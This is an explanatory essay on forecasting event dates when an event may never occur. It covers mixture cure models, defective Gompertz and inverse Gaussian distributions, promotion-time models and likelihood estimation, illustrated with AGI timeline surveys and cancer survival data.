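# Forecasting event dates when the event may never happen

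## What it means to give an event a date and a chance of never

In spring 2026 the median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave an 80% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that matches skilled people at nearly all mental work, would exist before 2100, and so a 20% chance that it would not. The panel is a group of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and forecasters with good track records who answer questions about AI every month. The figure appears in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). If AGI does arrive before 2100, the experts' median year for its arrival is 2050.

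Many forecasts include both a date and a chance that the event never happens. A doctor may expect a cancer to return within three years if it returns at all, and a parole board wants to know whether a released prisoner will reoffend and how soon. Most of the mathematics comes from survival analysis, the statistics of the time until an event, which engineers also use for machine breakdowns. The textbook version usually assumes that the event eventually happens in every case, as death does. Forecasters of AGI, relapse or reoffending have to drop that assumption.

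### A date that may be infinite

Let T be the time from now until the event, with T = ∞ if the event never happens. The possible outcomes are then all the dates from today onward, plus never. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, add the outcome T = ∞ when they extend their methods for judging forecasts to events that may not occur. Four functions describe the forecast.

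- F(t) = P(T ≤ t) is the probability that the event has happened by time t.
- S(t) = 1 − F(t) is the probability that it has not, which statisticians call the survival function.
- f(t) = F′(t) is the density, the probability per year around time t as seen from today.
- h(t) = f(t) / S(t) is the hazard, the rate at which the event happens at time t given that it has not happened before.

The density and the hazard are easy to mix up. If an event has a constant hazard of 5% a year, its density 50 years from now is only about 0.4% a year, because the event will very probably have happened by then. If it still hasn't happened by year 50, the hazard that year is 5%.

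The never share, π, is whatever probability the finite dates leave over:

π = P(T = ∞) = 1 − (the limit of F(t) as t grows).

If π is above zero, F climbs towards a ceiling below 1 and S levels off at π instead of falling to zero. Statisticians call such a distribution defective, or improper, which makes it sound like a mistake. It isn't one. Vila, Nakano and Dorea (2026), in *Unified formulas for conditional quantities and transportation functionals*, show that it becomes an ordinary distribution as soon as the point at infinity joins the list of outcomes, and they call the distinction "merely terminological". Their construction is a biased coin. With probability π the coin lands on "never" and T is infinite; otherwise nature draws a finite date from an ordinary distribution with survival function S_u. The result is

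S(t) = π + (1 − π) S_u(t),

a formula that Vila and colleagues trace to Berkson and Gage in 1952. Medical statisticians call it a mixture cure model, because in their case the patients who never relapse are the cured ones. Carbon atoms make a cleaner example. An atom from a random lump is almost certainly stable and will never decay, but a few atoms are carbon-14 and will. The survival curve for the lump falls a little, over thousands of years, and then stays flat.

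The hazard gives another way to see the same thing. If the hazard over the whole future adds up to infinity, the event is certain to happen eventually. If it adds up to a finite total, the event may never happen, and *A competing risks interpretation of Hawkes processes* (2020) gives the exact link: the total equals −ln(π). A never share of 20% therefore goes with a total hazard of 1.61. That paper studies processes in which one event can set off others, where stability requires a total below 1, and so a never share above 1/e, or about 37%. (It prints 63%, which is the ceiling on the chance that the event does happen.)

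A forecaster can give an event some chance of never happening, but an observer can't record that it never will, because observation always stops at some finite time C. The observer sees only min(T, C), so a T of infinity never appears in any data set. A case is censored when the observer knows only that the event had not happened by the last time anyone looked. *Non-parametric cure rate estimation under insufficient follow-up using extremes* (2018) points out that every cured patient is censored, but some censored patients are not cured and will relapse later. Censoring can be common. Taggart and colleagues looked at 665 occasions on which Australia's weather bureau issued seven-day forecasts for a river system. In over 81% of them the river did not reach even the minor flood level within the seven days, which does not mean that it never floods.

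### Forecasts A, B and C

Three invented forecasts make the definitions concrete. Suppose that each concerns the same event and that time runs in years from today.

Forecast A has a never share of 20%. If the event does arrive, its hazard is a constant 5% a year, so S(t) = 0.2 + 0.8 e^(−0.05t).

Forecast B assigns zero probability to the event never happening. It puts 80% weight on the 5% hazard and 20% on a hazard of 0.05% a year, under which the average wait is 2,000 years. Its survival function is S(t) = 0.8 e^(−0.05t) + 0.2 e^(−0.0005t).

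Forecast C is the plain case, with no never share and a constant hazard of 5% a year: S(t) = e^(−0.05t).

For A at 50 years, the sum is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.082 = 0.266, so there is a 26.6% chance that the event has not happened by then. The same calculation gives the other entries.

| Years from now | A: not happened yet | C: not happened yet | A: hazard per year | A: chance of never, if it has not happened yet |
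|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 4.0% | 20% |
| 10 | 68.5% | 60.7% | 3.5% | 29% |
| 50 | 26.6% | 8.2% | 1.2% | 75% |
| 100 | 20.5% | 0.7% | 0.13% | 97% |

The hazard in A falls even though the forecast's only rate, 5%, is constant, because that rate applies only if the event will eventually happen. Each year without the event makes it more likely that it will never happen, so the hazard for someone who does not know whether it will happen falls towards zero. The last column is π / S(t).

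The median of A is the time at which S(t) reaches one half. Setting 0.2 + 0.8 e^(−0.05t) = 0.5 gives e^(−0.05t) = 0.375 and t = 19.6 years, against 13.9 years for C. A's 75th percentile is 55 years, its 79th is 88 years, and its 79.9th is 134 years. From the 80th percentile up, every quantile is "never". If the chance of never were above one half, the median would also be "never".

The mean of A is infinite because A gives the event a one in five chance of never happening, which counts as an infinite wait. *what do you mean by a two year agi timeline*, a LessWrong forum post of April 2026 about AI forecasts, calls the expected arrival time "undefined" once someone puts any probability on never, and suggests that most people who state a "timeline" mean the median. The median is the better choice, because the mean depends almost entirely on the part of the forecast beyond the first century,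 which nobody alive today will be able to check. The survival curves of A and B stay within one percentage point of each other over that century, yet B has a mean of 416 years and A has an infinite one.

For A, a forecaster can report a conditional mean, the average wait given that the event happens, which is 20 years. Its closeness to the unconditional median of 19.6 years is a coincidence of the numbers chosen.

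### "Not by 2100", "never" and "if it happens, around 2050"

These three phrases describe different quantities, though people often treat them as versions of one forecast. Converting one into another requires information that forecasts frequently leave out.

Begin with "not by 2100". For any horizon τ,

S(τ) = π + P(the event happens after τ).

So the panel's 20% is an upper limit on its never share. An expert who is sure AGI will arrive but thinks it might take until 2150 could give that answer, and so could one who thinks AGI is either built this century or impossible. To get a never share from the 20%, a forecaster has to estimate how much of it belongs to arrivals after 2100, which the panel was not asked to do. In Forecast A, the same split at 100 years is 20 points of never and half a point of late arrival, but only because the 5% hazard leaves very little chance of arrival after a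 century.

Quantiles that fall beyond the end of the scale need the same care. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, summarised an older forecast of transformative AI (AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution) as a 78% chance by 2100, with a median of 2052 and a 90th percentile of ">2100". That 90th percentile could be 2110, 3000 or never.

The forecast "if it happens, around 2050" is conditional, and the panel's condition is arrival before 2100. The unconditional chance of arrival by year t is therefore F(t) = F(2100) × P(T ≤ t, given arrival before 2100). The panel's conditional answers were 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying each by F(2100) = 0.8 gives unconditional chances of 20%, 40% and 60%. The unconditional chance of AGI reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%, which a straight line between the 2050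 and 2065 answers puts at about 2057 or 2058. The Forecasting Research Institute's heading for these results gives 2050 as the median date and omits the condition. A reader who takes this to mean even odds by 2050 overestimates the chance by about ten percentage points.

The 40% is only a decent approximation. The 80% and the 2050 are medians of different people's answers to different questions, and the product of two medians need not equal the median of the products. Calculating the exact figure would require each expert's answers to both questions.

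Some conditional forecasts leave out the condition's time limit. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey of the same panel a month later, which asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave such an event a 62% chance by the end of 2050 and, "conditional on a major AI-driven harm event occurring", a 50% chance by 2035. If the condition means "occurring by 2050", the unconditional chance by 2035 is half of 62%, or 31%. If it means "occurring ever", the chance of the event ever occurring is between 62% and 100%, so the unconditional chance by 2035 is between 31% and 50%.

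The AGI question has the same gap between "before 2100" and "ever". Suppose an expert splits the panel's 20% into 10% for arrival after 2100 and 10% for never. The median arrival date, if AGI is ever built, then moves from 2050 to about 2054. It would move further if the expert gave more of the 20% to arrival after 2100.

| Statement | In symbols | Panel, spring 2026 | Forecast A |
|---|---|---|---|
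| Not by the horizon | S(τ) | 20%, for 2100 | 20.5%, at 100 years |
| Never | π | anywhere from 0% to 20% | 20% |
| Median date, if it happens by the horizon | F(t) = ½ F(τ) | 2050 | 13.7 years |
| Median date, if it ever happens | F(t) = ½ (1 − π) | 2050 or later | 13.9 years |
| Median date, no condition | F(t) = ½ | about 2058 | 19.6 years |

Going in the other direction, from an unconditional date to a conditional one, requires the never share π, because the conditional date distribution is F(t) / (1 − π). A conditional date alone gives no information about the never share. Forecasts A and C both have a conditional median of 13.9 years, but one of them gives a one in five chance that the event never happens.

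### What counts as happening

A small change in a question can change its never share. The panel's AGI question asked for the chance that more than half of the panelists will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. Its definition requires a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional, in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. A system that a company built and kept for its own use would not count, nor would one that cost ten times as much as a person. Adding conditions to a definition can only raise the never share or leave it unchanged, because every future that meets the longer list of conditions also meets the shorter one.

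Forecast dates also depend on how the event is defined. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, reports that as of February 2026, forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033, under a definition with four conditions. The 2033 median is 17 years earlier than the panel's conditional median and about 25 years earlier than its unconditional one. Different people made the two sets of forecasts, so the definition cannot explain the whole gap. But the panel's superforecasters, who have proven records of accurate prediction, gave a median of 2047 under the panel's wording, close to the experts' median. This suggests that the definition matters more than whether the forecaster is an AI specialist. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, finds that experts also give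 substantially different answers when a question is framed differently.

Forecasters can easily overlook whose actions count. In the later survey, the median expert gave even odds that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two models from the AI company Anthropic. The suspension did not count because the models had already been released. A restriction by China would not have counted either. Someone could be quite sure that governments will restrict AI and still give this event a sizeable chance of never happening.

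Finally, the chance of "never" depends on how long the future is assumed to be. In the formulas, "never" means at no point in an endless future. In conversation, it tends to mean something like "not while there are people around to do it". If time has no end, Forecast B's never share is zero, because even a hazard of 0.05% a year makes the event certain to happen eventually. If the people who could bring the event about are gone after 10,000 years, the never share is 0.1%, and if they are gone after 1,000 years, it is 12%. Two forecasters can therefore agree on the hazard in every year for the next thousand and still report never shares of 0% and 12%.

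## Choosing a distribution that leaves room for never

After defining the event and how long "never" lasts, a forecaster needs a curve that gives the probability that the event has happened by each year and levels off below 1. Statisticians have developed several families of such curves, mostly to describe patients who may or may not relapse. The choice among them matters because two curves with the same initial yearly risk and the same probability that the event never happens can still differ by five percentage points on the probability that it happens within fifty years.

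### The mixture model

The mixture cure model, S(t) = π + (1 − π) S_u(t), combines π, the probability that the event never happens, with S_u(t), an ordinary distribution of dates for the futures in which it does. Silpa, Sreedevi and Sankaran (2024), in *Regression analysis of cure rate models with competing risks*, credit the formula to Boag in 1949, three years before Berkson and Gage. Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness*, list credit scoring and engineering reliability among the fields that have since adopted cure models.

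The overall hazard takes two steps to derive. Only the futures with an arrival have dates, so the density of the whole forecast is (1 − π) f_u(t), where f_u is the density given arrival. Dividing by S(t), and writing h_u(t) for the hazard given arrival, produces

h(t) = h_u(t) × (1 − π) S_u(t) / S(t).

The fraction on the right is the probability that the event will ever happen, given that it has not happened yet. As t grows, the top of the fraction shrinks to zero while the bottom never drops below π, so the fraction goes to zero. If h_u is constant, the overall hazard also goes to zero, as it does in Forecast A.

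A constant h_u is the simplest choice, but h_u can also change over time. Suppose a forecaster thinks that the event, if it is coming at all, gets easier every year, so the hazard given arrival rises linearly, from 2.2% in year 10 to 4.4% in year 20 and 6.7% in year 30. With a never share of 20%, the overall hazard peaks at about 4% shortly after year 30 and falls below 1% by year 60, even though the hazard given arrival has reached 13%.

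The main advantage of the mixture is that its two inputs can be changed separately. A forecaster can update π on news about whether the event is possible and S_u on news about the speed of progress, and a reader can accept one input and reject the other.

However, π means little until the forecaster has also chosen the tail of S_u. *Survival Extrapolation Incorporating General Population Mortality Using Excess Hazard and Cure Models*, a tutorial on predicting long-term survival, compares seven cure models of the same patients, each with a different curve for the uncured. Five put the cured share between 58% and 67%. The other two put it at 0%, and one of those, built on the generalised gamma distribution, fitted the data best. Its curve for uncured patients was flexible enough to include a low but nonzero risk far into the future, which "effectively mimics cure", so the model needed no separate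 cured group. Forecast B's 0.05% hazard stands in for Forecast A's never share in the same way.

The biased coin behind the formula can also be misleading. Mixture models describe proportions in a population, and Mudunkotuwa and colleagues warn against using them to sort individual patients into cured and uncured. A forecast of a single event has no population, so the coin represents the forecaster's uncertainty, and the formula applies even if it isn't yet settled whether the event will ever happen. π therefore includes both the possibility that AGI turns out to be impossible and the possibility that people could have built it but lost the chance.

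### Distributions that level off by themselves

Some ordinary distributions become defective without any added never share, as soon as one of their parameters leaves its usual range. The Gompertz distribution is the best known. Its hazard changes by the same percentage every year:

h(t) = m e^(at),

where m is the starting hazard. Actuaries use it with a positive a, because the risk of death among adults grows in roughly this way. With a negative a the hazard shrinks each year, and the total over the whole future comes to only m/|a|. The survival function is

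S(t) = exp(−(m/a)(e^(at) − 1)),

and for negative a it stops falling at π = exp(m/a). *The Bivariate Defective Gompertz Distribution Based on Clayton Copula* (2020) credits this version to Cantor and Shuster in 1992.

The usual argument for a defective distribution is that it needs fewer parameters. Silpa and colleagues count one fewer than in the mixture, because the never share is calculated from a and m. Rodrigues, Borges and Santos (2021) point out in *A defective cure rate quantile regression model for male breast cancer data* that the analyst also doesn't have to decide beforehand whether a never share exists, because the parameter estimates will show it. In *A new approach for Bayesian joint modeling of longitudinal and cure-survival outcomes*, Silva Neto, Rue and colleagues (2025) fitted a Gompertz curve to treatment failure in a trial of epilepsy drugs. The fitted curve was defective,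 a sign that some patients' treatment may never fail.

Someone writing a forecast by hand has to choose two numbers for a defective Gompertz, m and a, and two for Forecast A, the never share and the 5%. The defective Gompertz needs one parameter fewer only when compared with a mixture whose arrival dates follow a Gompertz or something equally flexible.

The drawback of having fewer parameters is that they acquire what Rodrigues and colleagues call "overloaded functions", since the same numbers must describe both the cases that will have the event and the cases that won't. In a forecast, this means that the early shape of the curve fixes the never share. With a starting hazard of 4% a year, the Gompertz never share is 25% if the forecaster expects the hazard to be 3.0% in ten years, and 5% if the forecaster expects 3.5%. Hardly anyone could say which of those hazards is right for an event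 that has never happened, yet the choice changes the never share by 20 percentage points. Forecast A has a hazard of 3.54% after ten years and a never share of 20%, but a Gompertz with the same hazards today and in ten years has a never share of 3.8%.

One repair is to make the never share an input. Silva Neto, Louzada Neto and Tomazella (2025), in *Regression modeling for cure factors on uterine cancer data*, do this for a more general Gompertz so that they can relate each patient's chance of cure directly to surgery, age and disease stage. For the plain Gompertz, this gives S(t) = π^(1 − e^(at)), where π is the never share. But a forecaster who sets π at 20% and the starting hazard at 4% has then fixed the whole curve, because a has to be 0.04 / ln(0.2) = −0.02485.

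That Gompertz distribution has the same starting hazard and never share as Forecast A. At 50 years, e^(−0.02485 × 50) is 0.289, so the accumulated hazard is 1.61 × (1 − 0.289) = 1.145. S(50) is therefore e^(−1.145), or 31.8%, compared with 26.6% under Forecast A.

| Years from now | A: not happened yet | Gompertz: not happened yet | A: hazard per year | Gompertz: hazard per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
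| 0 | 100% | 100% | 4.00% | 4.00% |
| 10 | 68.5% | 70.2% | 3.54% | 3.12% |
| 50 | 26.6% | 31.8% | 1.24% | 1.15% |
| 100 | 20.5% | 22.9% | 0.13% | 0.33% |
| 200 | 20.0% | 20.2% | 0.001% | 0.03% |

The Gompertz hazard is lower than A's for the first 55 years and higher after that, so its curve falls behind A's and then catches up. Its median date is 22.7 years away, compared with 19.6 for A. It puts 2.9 percentage points on an arrival more than a century from now, compared with half a point for A.

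The reason shows up when the Gompertz is rewritten as a mixture, which is possible for any survival curve with a plateau. Rodrigues and colleagues do this by subtracting the never share, π, and rescaling: S_u(t) = (S(t) − π) / (1 − π). For the Gompertz above, the hazard given that the event eventually happens starts at 5%, as in A, but falls to 3.1% by year 50 and keeps falling towards 2.5%. A forecaster who picks the Gompertz for convenience therefore also assumes that, even when an event is certain to happen, its hazard falls over time. Someone might well believe that, but they should assume it deliberately.

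A defective Gompertz can only have a falling hazard, which *The Bivariate Defective Gompertz Distribution Based on Clayton Copula* calls "an important limitation". A forecaster who thinks that AGI is more likely to arrive in any given year of the 2030s than this year needs a rising hazard. That requires a positive *a*, which makes the probability of never exactly zero. The generalised Gompertz that Rodrigues and colleagues use for men with breast cancer raises the ordinary Gompertz F(t) to a power. With a power above 1, the hazard can start at zero, rise and then fall. But this version has three parameters, so it loses the ordinary Gompertz's advantage of having fewer.

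### An event as a barrier that a random walk may miss

The inverse Gaussian distribution reaches a never share by another route, and this one comes with a mechanism. Lee and Whitmore (2006), in *Threshold Regression for Survival Analysis*, review models in which some quantity wanders at random and the event happens when it first touches a barrier. One of their examples is Lancaster's 1972 model of industrial strikes. The wandering quantity is the distance between the positions of management and labour, and the strike ends when the distance reaches zero. Let the walk start at a distance x₀, drift by μ a year on average and have a variance of σ² a year. If it drifts towards the barrier it is sure to arrive, and the arrival time follows an ordinary inverse Gaussian. If it drifts away, it may still hit the barrier by luck, and the chance that it ever does is

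P(T < ∞) = exp(−2 x₀ μ / σ²).

The remaining probability is the chance that the event never happens. Lee and Whitmore mention stocks that never reach $100 and marriages that never end in divorce. *Joint Modeling of Multiple Longitudinal Biomarkers and Survival Outcomes via Threshold Regression* (2025) applies the idea to health, where a walk that can move both ways is a natural choice because patients improve as well as deteriorate.

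Unlike the defective Gompertz, the walk has a hazard that starts at zero, because it needs time to cover the distance, and then rises and falls. But it ties the never share to the tail even more tightly. The date depends only on the ratios between x₀, μ and σ, which leaves two free parameters. Setting the never share at 20% and the median date given arrival at Forecast A's 13.9 years fixes both. The walk then drifts away from the barrier by 1.4% of its starting distance a year, with random yearly movements of about 35% of that distance. Its chance of not having arrived is 39% after 50 years and 31% after 100, compared with 27% and 20.5% for A. Given arrival, its mean wait is 71 years, compared with 20 for A.

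Most walks that reach the barrier do so early, but some wander far away first and arrive generations later. The forecaster chose a 20% chance that the event never happens and a median of 13.9 years, but the distribution also implies an 11% chance that it happens after the first century. This distribution makes sense when a real quantity is approaching a real threshold and someone has measured how much it varies from year to year. If the walk is only a metaphor, the forecaster has no evidence for these late arrivals.

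### Adding up the hazard

For all of these curves, a never share π exists exactly when the accumulated hazard has a finite limit, which is −ln(π). This follows from S(t) = exp(−H(t)), where H(t) is the hazard accumulated from now until time t. A forecaster who has written down yearly hazards can use this rule to quickly check what they imply about the chance that the event never happens.

A hazard that falls towards zero can still fail the test. A hazard of 1/(25 + t), for example, is 4% today, 2% in 25 years and 0.8% in a century, but its sum grows without limit. The survival function is 25/(25 + t), which is 20% at year 100, 2.4% at year 1,000 and approaches zero. This forecast has no never share, although its mean wait is infinite. If the hazard instead falls with the square of the time, as 25/(25 + t)², it also starts at 4%, but its sum is exactly 1 and the never share is e^(−1), about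 37%. If the hazard always stays above some fixed positive level, however low, the never share is zero, as in Forecast B.

The promotion-time model builds the ceiling in from the start. Bremhorst and Lambert (2013), in *Flexible estimation in cure survival models using Bayesian P-splines*, explain its origin in cancer research. A patient carries some number N of carcinogenic cells, and N follows a Poisson distribution (the standard model for counts of independent rare things) with mean θ. Each cell takes a random time, with distribution F0, to grow into a tumour that doctors can detect, and the first one to do so counts as the event. By time t each cell has finished with probability F0(t), so the number of finished cells is itself Poisson, with mean θF0(t). The chance that this number is still zero is

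S(t) = exp(−θF0(t)).

F0 is an ordinary distribution that rises to 1, so the curve levels off at exp(−θ), the chance that the patient had no such cells to begin with. If 20% of patients never have the event, the average number of cells is 1.61.

The promotion-time formula does not require the biological interpretation. *Analysis of survival data with cure fraction and variable selection* (Su, Chiou and colleagues, 2022) uses the same formula under the name "bounded cumulative hazard model". Dividing any accumulated hazard that has a ceiling θ by θ gives an ordinary distribution F0, so every forecast with a positive never share can be written in either the promotion-time form or the mixture form. The two formulas therefore make no competing claims about the world. They lead to different forecasts only when the forecaster puts a simple distribution into each. A constant 5% hazard for S_u in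 the mixture gives Forecast A. An exponential distribution for F0 in the promotion-time formula gives a Gompertz, and with θ = 1.61 and a rate of 2.485% it gives exactly the Gompertz in the table above.

This also explains why the hazard given arrival falls over time in that Gompertz. Futures in which the event arrives start with about two possible triggers on average, each with a hazard of 2.485%, which add up to the 5%. After many years without the event, probably only one trigger is left, so the hazard given arrival has fallen by about half.

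The two forms differ in how the never share changes when people try harder. In the promotion-time model, the natural adjustment is to θ. Doubling θ doubles the hazard in every year and squares the never share, so 20% becomes 4%; halving it gives 45%. Silva Neto, Rue and colleagues prove a corresponding result for the Gompertz. If the curve is defective, it stays defective when each patient's hazard has its own multiplier, and only the level of the plateau changes. In the mixture, the natural adjustment is to the hazard given arrival, and doubling that leaves the never share at 20%.

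Whether extra effort lowers the chance of never depends on why the event may never happen. If it may be impossible, effort can bring the date forward but can't change the probability of never. Effort should reduce that probability if the risk is that too few people are trying before the opportunity passes, and a forecast that holds π fixed will then understate what effort can do. A forecaster may want to allow for both effects, as Bremhorst and Lambert do by letting a patient's characteristics separately affect the expected number of cells and how fast they grow.

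The promotion-time form cannot give a never share of zero for any finite θ, so a forecaster who wants to allow for the event being certain to happen has to add that possibility separately. The form also assumes that triggers act independently, which may be a fair simplification for cells but is a poor one for, say, rival research programmes that all depend on the same chips.

### One last bin: "after year X or never"

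Instead of using a curve, a forecaster can assign probabilities to a few ranges of dates and put the remainder in a last bin, "after 2100 or never". This bin needs no formula, and on 1 January 2101 anyone can check whether the event has happened. The AI panel put 20% in a bin of this kind for AGI.

The last bin, like any "not by 2100", combines the probability that the event never happens with the probability that it happens late. With X at 100 years, Forecast A puts 20.5% in this bin, nearly all of it for the event never happening. The forecast with a hazard of 1/(25 + t) puts 20% there, all of it for late arrival. From the bins alone, the two forecasts seem to say almost the same thing about the far future. With X at 500 years, A's last bin still holds 20%, while the other's holds only 4.8%.

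The same ambiguity appears in data, where the last bin consists of everyone who had not had the event when the study stopped. Silpa and colleagues analyse 3,000 people who started HIV treatment in sub-Saharan Africa, with death and loss of contact with the clinic as the events. Over the follow-up, 2,154 of them had neither, and Silpa and colleagues take this as a strong indication that the population includes cured individuals. But none of these people are immune to death. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues suggest a more careful reading for studies of mortality, in which the "cured" are those whose risk becomes negligible after long enough follow-up. A censored patient may be cured or may have the event later. A forecaster who reports only a last bin leaves the reader with the same ambiguity, but could have stated how the probability was split between never and later.

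The forecaster can fix this by splitting the last bin into "after year X" and "never", which requires one more number. The split keeps all the information in the first version and adds the probability that the event never happens. If the forecaster cannot decide on a split, a range is still informative. For example, "between 5 and 15 of these 20 points are never" rules out both of the forecasts above.

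### Which form for which purpose

| What the forecast is for | Form to use | What to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Letting readers argue about "whether" and "when" separately | Mixture | State the tail of the dates as well as π |
| Working from a hazard that changes over the years | Accumulated hazard | Check whether the sum has a ceiling |
| An event with many independent possible triggers | Promotion time | Doubling the triggers squares π |
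| A measured quantity that may or may not reach a threshold | Inverse Gaussian | A high chance of eventual arrival brings a very long tail |
| A small data set in which the hazard seems to be fading | Defective Gompertz | A hazard that first rises rules it out |
| Collecting answers that a known date will settle | Last bin, split in two | The "never" part stays unsettled |

For a single event such as AGI, the mixture is usually the best form to publish, even if the forecaster reasoned in another form, because it shows the never share as an explicit choice. The other forms are useful for checking it. A forecaster who chose a 20% never share can compute the yearly hazards it implies and judge whether they look reasonable. One who started with hazards can add them up to find the never share and decide whether they would defend it.

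## Estimating the never share when many similar cases can be followed

A forecaster of AGI has to choose a never share, but a cancer hospital can estimate one by following hundreds of patients treated for the same disease. The hospital cannot simply count the cured, because a patient who is still well when observation stops may relapse later. Statisticians handle this by calculating the probability of each patient's record, allowing for the possibility that the patient is cured and the possibility that they are not.

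### What each case contributes

Suppose the cases are independent and follow the same mixture model, with density f_u and survival function S_u for those that can have the event. Each case gives one of two kinds of record.

If a case had the event at time t, it contributes the model's density at that date:

(1 − π) f_u(t).

If a case was still waiting when observation stopped at time C, it may never have the event or may have it later. The observer can't tell which, so the case contributes the probability of both together:

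π + (1 − π) S_u(C).

Multiplying the contributions of all the cases gives the likelihood, which is the probability of all the records for a given π and S_u. The estimates are the values of π and S_u that maximize it. *Predicting Criminal Recidivism Using "Split Population" Survival Time Models* (Schmidt and Witte, 1987) uses this likelihood for people released from prison, some of whom never return.

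Records often don't give the exact date of an event. In the HIV data that Silpa and colleagues analyse, the clinic knows only that an event fell between two visits, at times U and V. In the mixture model, such a case would contribute (1 − π)[S_u(U) − S_u(V)] to the likelihood.

The likelihood is easiest to understand when observation lasts so long that S_u(C) is practically zero. Each waiting case then contributes π, and each event contributes 1 − π times a factor for its date. If k cases had the event and m did not, the best estimate of π is m / (m + k), the share of cases still waiting. The rest of the method corrects for ending observation sooner.

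The method also works only if observation ends for reasons unrelated to the event. A hospital can use the formula unchanged if it loses touch with patients because they have moved house. But if patients stop coming because they feel ill, the formula counts them as ordinary waiting cases, and the estimated never share comes out too high.

### Fitting the model

The usual way to find the best values is the expectation-maximisation algorithm. It starts with a guess at π and the dates, then alternates between two easy steps until the estimates stop changing. The first step uses the current estimates to divide each waiting case into a part that will never have the event and a part that will have it later. The second re-estimates π and the dates as if that division were correct.

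If 1,000 cases behave exactly as in Forecast A, with a never share of 20% and a hazard of 5% a year for the rest, then after 60 years 760 have had the event and 240 have not. Of the 240, 200 will never have it and 40 will have it late, but the observer doesn't know this split.

The calculation starts by treating all 240 waiting cases as never, which gives a never share of 24% and a hazard of 5.9%. But at that hazard, some cases would still be waiting after 60 years and have the event later. Each waiting case therefore has about a 92% chance of being never and an 8% chance of being late, so the never share drops to 22.0%. Counting the late cases' years of waiting then lowers the hazard to 5.4%. Repeating these steps gives never shares of 21.1%, 20.6% and 20.4%, and the estimates settle at a never share of 20% and a hazard of 5%.

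Chance affects estimates from real samples, and the size of its effect depends heavily on how long the cases are observed. The table gives the standard error (the typical size of the error) of the estimated never share for 1,000 such cases.

| Years of observation | Events seen | Still waiting | Standard error of the never share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 315 | 685 | 25 points |
| 20 | 506 | 494 | 7.8 points |
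| 60 | 760 | 240 | 1.6 points |
| No limit | 800 | 200 | 1.3 points |

With ten years of data, the observer can hardly distinguish a true never share of 20% from zero, even after seeing more than 300 events. Reducing the uncertainty from 25 points to 1.6 by adding cases instead of years would take roughly 250,000 cases. These figures also assume the observer knows that the hazard given arrival is constant. If the observer is unsure of its shape, the uncertainty is greater than the table shows.

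*A 2-step estimation procedure for semiparametric mixture cure models* (Musta, Patilea and Van Keilegom, 2022) also lists problems that arise in small samples: large errors, runs of the algorithm that fail to converge, and estimates of the cured share that change depending on which variables are in the model of dates. If the model of dates is wrong, some of the error carries over into the estimated cured share, because the algorithm estimates both together.

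### Separating whether from when

Because cases are rarely identical, analysts let each person's characteristics affect both the chance of ever having the event and its date if it happens. They usually estimate the chance with a logistic model, which turns a weighted sum of characteristics into a probability between 0 and 1. A second set of weights shifts the date. The same characteristic can appear in both parts, with different weights.

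Doctors want to estimate the cured share separately from the timing of relapse because some treatments cure patients and others only delay relapse. Suppose untreated patients follow Forecast A, with months in place of years. One drug raises the cured share from 20% to 30% without changing when the remaining patients relapse. Another leaves the cured share at 20% but halves the monthly hazard of relapse, from 5% to 2.5%.

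| Months | No drug: no relapse yet | Drug that cures: no relapse yet | Drug that delays: no relapse yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 68.5% | 72.5% | 82.3% |
| 100 | 20.5% | 30.5% | 26.6% |

The delaying drug looks much better at ten months, but the curing drug is ahead at 100 months and stays ahead. A model with a single effect per drug would have to average these results, so which drug appeared better would depend on when the trial stopped.

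Musta and colleagues try to make the estimate of whether the event will happen depend less on the model of when it happens. They first use the standard method to rank patients by their estimated chance of cure. For each patient, they then find the level at which the survival curve of similarly ranked patients stops falling, and fit the logistic model to those levels. This reduced the error considerably in simulations. On two sets of melanoma data, it could lead to different conclusions from the standard method, so a doctor reading either analysis should consider how much the conclusions depend on the method.

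### Cancer patients

Boag's 1949 paper seems to have been the first to fit such a model, according to *Mixture cure model methodology in survival analysis* (Maller, Resnick and colleagues, 2024). Boag collected records from several English treatment centres and noticed that the survival times of patients who died fit a lognormal distribution quite well, meaning that their logarithms followed a bell curve. He reasoned that if doctors had caught the disease early, an analysis ten years later would find the same distribution among the dead, "together with a large group of patients who were still alive and symptom-free". He concluded that the treatment had permanently cured some of these survivors.

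Boag fitted his model to 121 women with breast cancer and found a cured group. Maller and colleagues reanalyzed the same data with the Kaplan-Meier estimator, the standard way to draw a survival curve without assuming a formula for it. At each death, the estimator multiplies the current survival estimate by the fraction of patients still under observation who survived that moment. Patients lost to follow-up count only until they were last observed.

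The curve for Boag's patients levels off at 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of 19% to 48%. Only one death occurs after about 90 months, at 120.6 months. Maller and colleagues also fitted a mixture with a flexible hazard for the uncured, which came out close to constant. The women's survival pattern was therefore much like Forecast A, but on a scale of months and with a larger never share.

An interval 29 points wide is imprecise by modern standards, and Maller and colleagues say it is only approximate. They add that a survival curve can end above zero by chance, even when no patients are cured, if the last few under observation happen not to have died. Still, 121 patients were enough to conclude that some are cured, which requires only modest precision.

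Cured patients still die of other causes. Boag allowed for such deaths by saying that patients in the uncured group would die of cancer only "if they do not previously die from other causes". In 1952, Berkson and Gage gave cured patients the death rate of the general population and added a constant death rate from cancer for the rest. In their model, the never share is the share of patients who will never die of the cancer, and a doctor can estimate it even though everyone in the study will eventually die.

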